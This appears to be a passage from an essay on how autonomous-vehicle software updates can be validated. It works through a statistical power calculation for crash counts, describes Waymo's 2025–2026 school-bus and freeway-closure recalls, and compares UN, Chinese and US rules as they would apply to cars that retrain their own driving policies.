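Suppose a developer knows the current version's crash rate and wants to detect an update that raises it by 20%. The test should have 95% one-sided confidence, so that it raises a false alarm for at most one in 20 harmless updates, and 80% power, so that it detects four out of five updates that raise the crash rate by 20%.

Let $E$ be the number of crashes expected at the old rate. The actual number varies around its average by chance, and for a Poisson count of this size, the square root of the number has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the average is. The two averages therefore have to be far enough apart to satisfy

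$$\sqrt{1.2E}-\sqrt{E} \;=\; \tfrac12\,(1.645+0.842).$$

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The left side is $0.0954\sqrt{E}$, which gives $E \approx 170$. Other approximations give values between 165 and 190, and an exact calculation gives about 175.

The next table shows how many miles Waymo's fleet would have to drive, at its current crash rates, to reach 175 expected crashes. The rate for police-reportable crashes comes from the insurance institute's count. According to EVwire, the fleet drives a little over 4 million miles a week.

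| Outcome | Crashes per million miles | Miles needed | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 140 million | 8 months |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 260 million | 15 months |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.295 | 590 million | almost 3 years |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 16 billion | about 76 years |

No release stays in use long enough for this test. If one did, a version that is 20% worse would cause 35 extra injury crashes before the test gave a result. The old crash rate is also not known exactly. If it is estimated from a single earlier release that drove the same distance, the test requires about 340 expected crashes per release.

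Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles to compare one quarter with the next, at least for injury crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) puts the total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. Over that distance, 34 injury crashes would be expected, which is enough to detect a rise of about 45%.

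Crash counts are better at revealing large faults. If an update tripled the rate of injury crashes, the increase would be detectable in the time the previous version would be expected to have about three such crashes, or a little more than a week of driving by the whole fleet. A staged rollout exposes fewer people to a bad update by installing it in only some of the cars at first, but this also slows detection. With the update in 5% of the fleet, detecting the same fault would take around five months.

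Developers can count near misses and traffic violations instead, since they are more common than crashes. Near misses may not predict crashes, but a violation can be a fault in its own right. The school-bus and freeway recalls described next both began with violations rather than crashes.

### An update that made cars pass school buses

Waymo's software had for some time included features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

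The fault came from the combination of the two parts, neither of which was obviously defective. An approval check that tested only whether the new predictions were more accurate could well have passed the release. A self-evolving policy would have the same problem whenever one component improved after the others had adapted to its old version.

The software was in broad use by mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating an increase in such events found the cause. The Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix on 30 October. The rollout to all affected cars began on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. By then, Waymo had received 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

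There were no collisions, so an approval check based on crash counts would not have detected the fault. Passing a stopped school bus is still dangerous, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, notes that it violates Texas traffic law.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's hotfix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it.

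This shows that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have helped. The faulty software was in broad use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school followed the repair. Even if the hotfix had cut incidents per school day by three quarters, slightly more than half of all incidents would have happened after it, or more if the fleet grew. To judge the repair, the regulator needs to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it.

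### A freeway repair that did not hold

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

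Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. The company started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The same kind of incident happened again in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from all California freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions.

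Waymo stopped freeway service across the country and filed another recall. Waymo was still working on the remedy at that point and had no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

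It is not clear whether the cars failed in November for the same reason as in May. Either way, a software fix that had passed Waymo's tests still let cars drive into closed lanes. Construction crews can arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many ways, so passing tests on known layouts may be weak evidence that the software will handle a new one. The low crash rate on surface streets does not address this problem, because that comparison excludes freeways.

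Shared mistakes also make incident statistics less certain. A Poisson calculation treats incidents as independent, but seven cars made the same mistake on the same day because they had the same software and met similar conditions. If every underlying cause produced seven incidents, a test would need about seven times as many incidents to reach the same certainty. Cars that learned separately might make more varied mistakes, but the operator would have to find and repair them one car at a time.

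### What the law requires of a software change

The rules differ mainly in whether a regulator gets involved before an update or after something has gone wrong. They all assume that a manufacturer decides on a change and can describe it.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. A manufacturer needs a certified management system for recording which software each vehicle has, checking which systems an update affects and confirming that the vehicle can install it safely. If an update affects a system that the authorities have approved, such as the brakes or steering, the manufacturer may need to get that approval extended before releasing the update.

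A car that retrains its own network has no software release for the manufacturer to assess. After an afternoon of driving, its policy could differ from the approved one under the same version number. A manufacturer might argue that the approval covers the learning algorithm and every policy it can produce. To support that argument, it would need something like a safety guard that works with any policy, or a proven limit on how far the policy can change.

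A second UN regulation deals with automated driving itself. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to show through a safety case that their vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. The database GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

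The regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July 2026 and gave member countries six months from its notice to object. A parallel proposal would create a global technical regulation, which countries outside the European approval system could also adopt. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, this proposal would require manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and then monitor them after deployment.

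A safety case for a self-evolving car would be much harder to write than one for a fixed policy, because every change would require either new tests or a guarantee like those for guards and confined updates. Monitoring after deployment would help catch bad changes, but only after enough incidents had occurred to reveal them.

Under rules from 2022, manufacturers in China must file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before releasing them. Updates that involve automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the system rather than the driver monitors the road, also need the ministry's approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision and told companies not to release software without adequate testing. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, similar in approach to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January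 2026.

These rules leave the least room for learning in the car. A manufacturer can't file a description of a change that has not happened yet and may differ in every vehicle. Central retraining fits the rules much better, because the cars can send back data all year while the manufacturer submits a few finished versions.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can install new driving software without federal approval. If a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must repair the defect free of charge and report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

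Companies often file a recall after they have already fixed the software. Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) in May 2025 for software older than its release of 7 November 2024. Waymo also finished the update for the second recall of November 2026 about two weeks before filing. That recall concerned cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic.

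A company can also file a recall before it has a final remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that slowed down for a flooded lane on faster roads but might not stop. When Waymo filed in May 2026, it had already tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but it had no permanent repair, and NHTSA asked it to describe one. Such restrictions are useful for a changing policy because they protect people whatever the policy has learned, as long as the operator can recognise the dangerous conditions.

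On paper, US law is therefore the most open to a car that learns on its own. No federal rule requires permission for each change, although a state can take away the right to drive, as California did on its freeways. When the first defect appeared, the manufacturer would have difficulty identifying the affected cars, because two cars with the same original software could have learned different things and only one might be dangerous. The manufacturer would need a record of every policy each car had used, and would have to stop the cars from learning the fault again after the repair.
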